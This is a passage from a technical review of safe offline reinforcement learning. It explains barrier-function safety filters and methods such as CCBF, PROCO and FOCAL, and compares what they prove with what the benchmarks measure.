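| 45 m | 5 | −3.75 |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 |
| 39 m | −1 | −5.25, more than the brakes can deliver |

If the late-braking clone proposes to coast at 45 metres, the filter makes it brake at 3.75 metres per second squared. To find the smallest correction to a proposed action $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$, the filter solves

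$$\min_u\; \lVert u - \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition}$$

This is a *quadratic program* because it minimizes a squared distance subject to a linear constraint on $u$. Standard software can solve it quickly enough for real-time control.

A theorem from control theory guarantees that a system which starts with $B \ge 0$ and always satisfies the condition keeps $B \ge 0$ forever, provided the controller responds smoothly enough to the state. The filter needs correct dynamics and a valid barrier, meaning one for which a permitted action always exists. If the car needs 50 metres to stop in the rain, the filter would still calculate $B = 5$ at 45 metres and brake gently, although the crash is already certain.

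### Learning a barrier that distrusts unfamiliar states

An engineer can write down a barrier function that keeps a car from hitting a wall, but can rarely do so for a robot that has many joints or relies on camera images. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) train a barrier function from recorded trajectories, with each state labeled safe or unsafe. They also learn the dynamics when these are unknown.

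Most of the training loss makes $B$ positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and makes recorded safe steps satisfy the barrier condition. The result could still be falsely high in places the data do not cover. Tabbara and Sibai therefore add a term modelled on CQL. At each recorded safe state they draw random actions, predict the next states with the dynamics model, and lower

$$\tau \ln \sum_{v} e^{B(x'_v)/\tau}$$

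where $x'_v$ is the predicted state after action $v$. This is a smooth version of the maximum, so the loss mainly pushes down the highest score. If the predicted states score 2, 0.5 and −1 and $\tau = 0.1$, almost the whole push falls on the 2. Near the data, the other terms hold the scores up. Elsewhere nothing does, so unfamiliar states end up looking less safe. They call the result a conservative control barrier function, or CCBF.

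In one test, an agent had to reach a goal around an obstacle using only images from above. The figures are for a cloned policy over 50 runs:

| Filter | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 36% |
| Learned barrier without the conservative term | 68% | 6% |
| CCBF | 86% | 0% |

In the image-based task, the conservative term improved both safety and success. It made no clear difference in a simpler version where the agent knew its exact position, because both filters prevented all collisions. Fifty runs without a collision are also compatible with a true collision rate of almost 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With a different controller in the image-based task, 4 per cent of runs with CCBF ended in a collision and only 58 per cent reached the goal.

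A poor filter can make a policy less safe. Across five policies for a swimming robot, the average normalised cost was 1.49 without a filter, 0.59 with CCBF and 2.34 with the ordinary learned barrier. It reached 5.1 with iDBF, an earlier method that labels a state unsafe outright if it follows from an action that a cloned policy would rarely take. Even with CCBF, one of the five policies exceeded the limit. FISOR had a cost of 0.01 on this task, but its reward was −0.08.

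Tayal and colleagues argue that CCBF ties safety too closely to familiarity and does not account for how the system could move towards danger. Their V-OCBF learns its barrier without a dynamics model by applying the discounted hazard update, with its signs reversed, to recorded next states. The quadratic program still needs the dynamics when the robot is running.

### What if the data contain no violations?

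The hazard update learns what is dangerous from recorded violations. If the data contain no violations, $h$ is −1 at every recorded state, and so is every hazard value the update produces. This problem does not show up in DSRL because its datasets mix cautious and reckless behaviour. Keswani and colleagues found that trajectories without any cost made up less than 3 per cent of the datasets they examined.

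*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses datasets with at most 100 unsafe steps, or none. Its method, PROCO, uses a large language model to write a cost function from a written description of the safety rule. PROCO checks this function against the available data and has the language model revise it if it misses a known violation or marks too many safe states as unsafe. It then runs the policy in a learned model of the environment, adds noise to the actions, and keeps the simulated trajectories that end in unsafe states to provide the examples missing from the dataset.

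For simulated steps, PROCO makes the hazard update more cautious. Each of $N$ models in an ensemble predicts a next state, $s'_1$ to $s'_N$, and the update uses the worst of them:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s'_1),\, \dots,\, V_h(s'_N)\}$$

Xue and colleagues prove that this estimate is never lower than the hazard value under any single model in the ensemble.

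The language model is instructed to be stricter than the rule and also count states close to a violation as unsafe. This shortens the path from a doomed state to the nearest unsafe one, so model errors have less time to build up and discounting has less effect. With the numbers used above and a perfect model, Xue and colleagues' lower bound for the hazard is again $26\gamma^n - 1$, and a stricter rule makes $n$ smaller.

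### Pessimism about hazards

PBRL subtracts its uncertainty from an estimated value, so it avoids unfamiliar actions whether they are dangerous or not. Applied to hazards, the same idea supports safety directly. A pessimistic rule would allow an action only if

$$Q_h(s,a) + \beta\, U(s,a) \le 0$$

where $U$ is the uncertainty about the hazard. The rule blocks a dangerous action however often it appears in the data, because its estimated hazard is positive. It blocks an unfamiliar one because $U$ is large. Only actions that are both well recorded and harmless pass.

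The methods above contain simpler versions of this. CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, FISOR and FOCAL use the higher of two hazard estimates, PROCO takes the worst prediction of an ensemble, and CCBF lowers the safety score of unfamiliar states. Keswani and colleagues leave an explicit uncertainty penalty on the hazard to future work. Too much caution hurts performance, as CPQ's driving scores show, because an agent has no reason to pursue its task if every action looks dangerous.

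Pessimism about missing data also does not solve the problem of random outcomes. The delivery robot's shortcut led to a collision on about 1 per cent of nearly 10,000 trips. A network trained with squared error learns the average target, which with $\gamma = 0.99$ is

$$-0.01 + 0.99\,(0.99 \times (-1) + 0.01 \times 25) \approx -0.74$$

The shortcut counts as safe, and more data would not change that. With these settings, the estimated hazard becomes positive only when the chance of an immediate violation exceeds about 3.9 per cent. MoViL's check on actions is stricter but would still allow an action with a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking the rule. An agent that took that risk at each of 1,000 independent steps would almost certainly break the rule at least once.

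### What is proved and what is measured

The theorems concern exact quantities, or learned ones whose errors stay within an assumed bound:

| Method | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR | Actions with zero or negative hazard keep the agent in feasible states | Exact hazard values |
| MoViL | The learned sets keep well-covered safe states and exclude doomed ones | Deterministic transitions, bounded classifier error, enough recorded safe behaviour |
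| Barrier filter | An agent that starts in the safe region stays there | Valid barrier, correct dynamics, smooth controller |
| V-OCBF | The next step stays in the safe region | Control-affine dynamics, no learning error |
| PROCO | Doomed states receive a positive hazard | True dynamics included in the ensemble, violation within a fixed number of steps whatever the agent does, discount factor close enough to 1 |

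Tabbara and Sibai state that CCBF has no formal guarantee, and Keswani and colleagues state that FOCAL does not formally guarantee safety at every step. Like FISOR, FOCAL divides states into feasible and infeasible, but it replaces FISOR's diffusion model with a network that generates an action in a single pass. FOCAL took 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps of a walking task, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

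The experiments measure total cost per episode, usually as a fraction of a limit that differs between papers. Multiplying by the limit makes the figures comparable. Each cell shows the average normalised reward, then the average total cost per episode:

| Method | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|
| FISOR, from Zheng and colleagues | 0.39, 0.5 | 0.36, 1.25 |
| FISOR, from Wang and Zhang | 0.43, 1.7 | 0.40, 3.8 |
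| FOCAL | 0.54, 0.85 | 0.35, 3.5 |
| MoViL | 0.56, 0.4 | 0.58, 0.3 |

FISOR's cost was about three times as high in the second evaluation as in the first, and in the second it exceeded even the looser limit of 10 on one driving task. Small gaps between methods are hard to interpret when two tests of the same method differ this much. MoViL's costs are low, but they rounded to zero on only five of its 17 tasks, so it still broke the rule at least occasionally on the other 12.

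Keswani and colleagues also tested the hazard estimates themselves, which few papers do. For every step at or before a violation in the same episode, they checked whether FOCAL had classed the chosen action as feasible. It had for 12.5 per cent of these steps on a task where a car drives in a circle, 22.1 per cent on the same task with a four-legged robot, and 25.7 per cent for a flying drone. The reported error rates imply that about 16 per cent of the car's steps came at or before a violation. Yet the paper's main results give the car an average cost of 0.00, so the two evaluations do not appear to describe the same behaviour.

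Even if a method truly had no violations in testing, that would be limited evidence of its safety. The benchmark results typically rest on 60 episodes per task, 20 for each of three training runs. If none of the 60 contained a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 5 per cent of episodes, at 95 per cent confidence.
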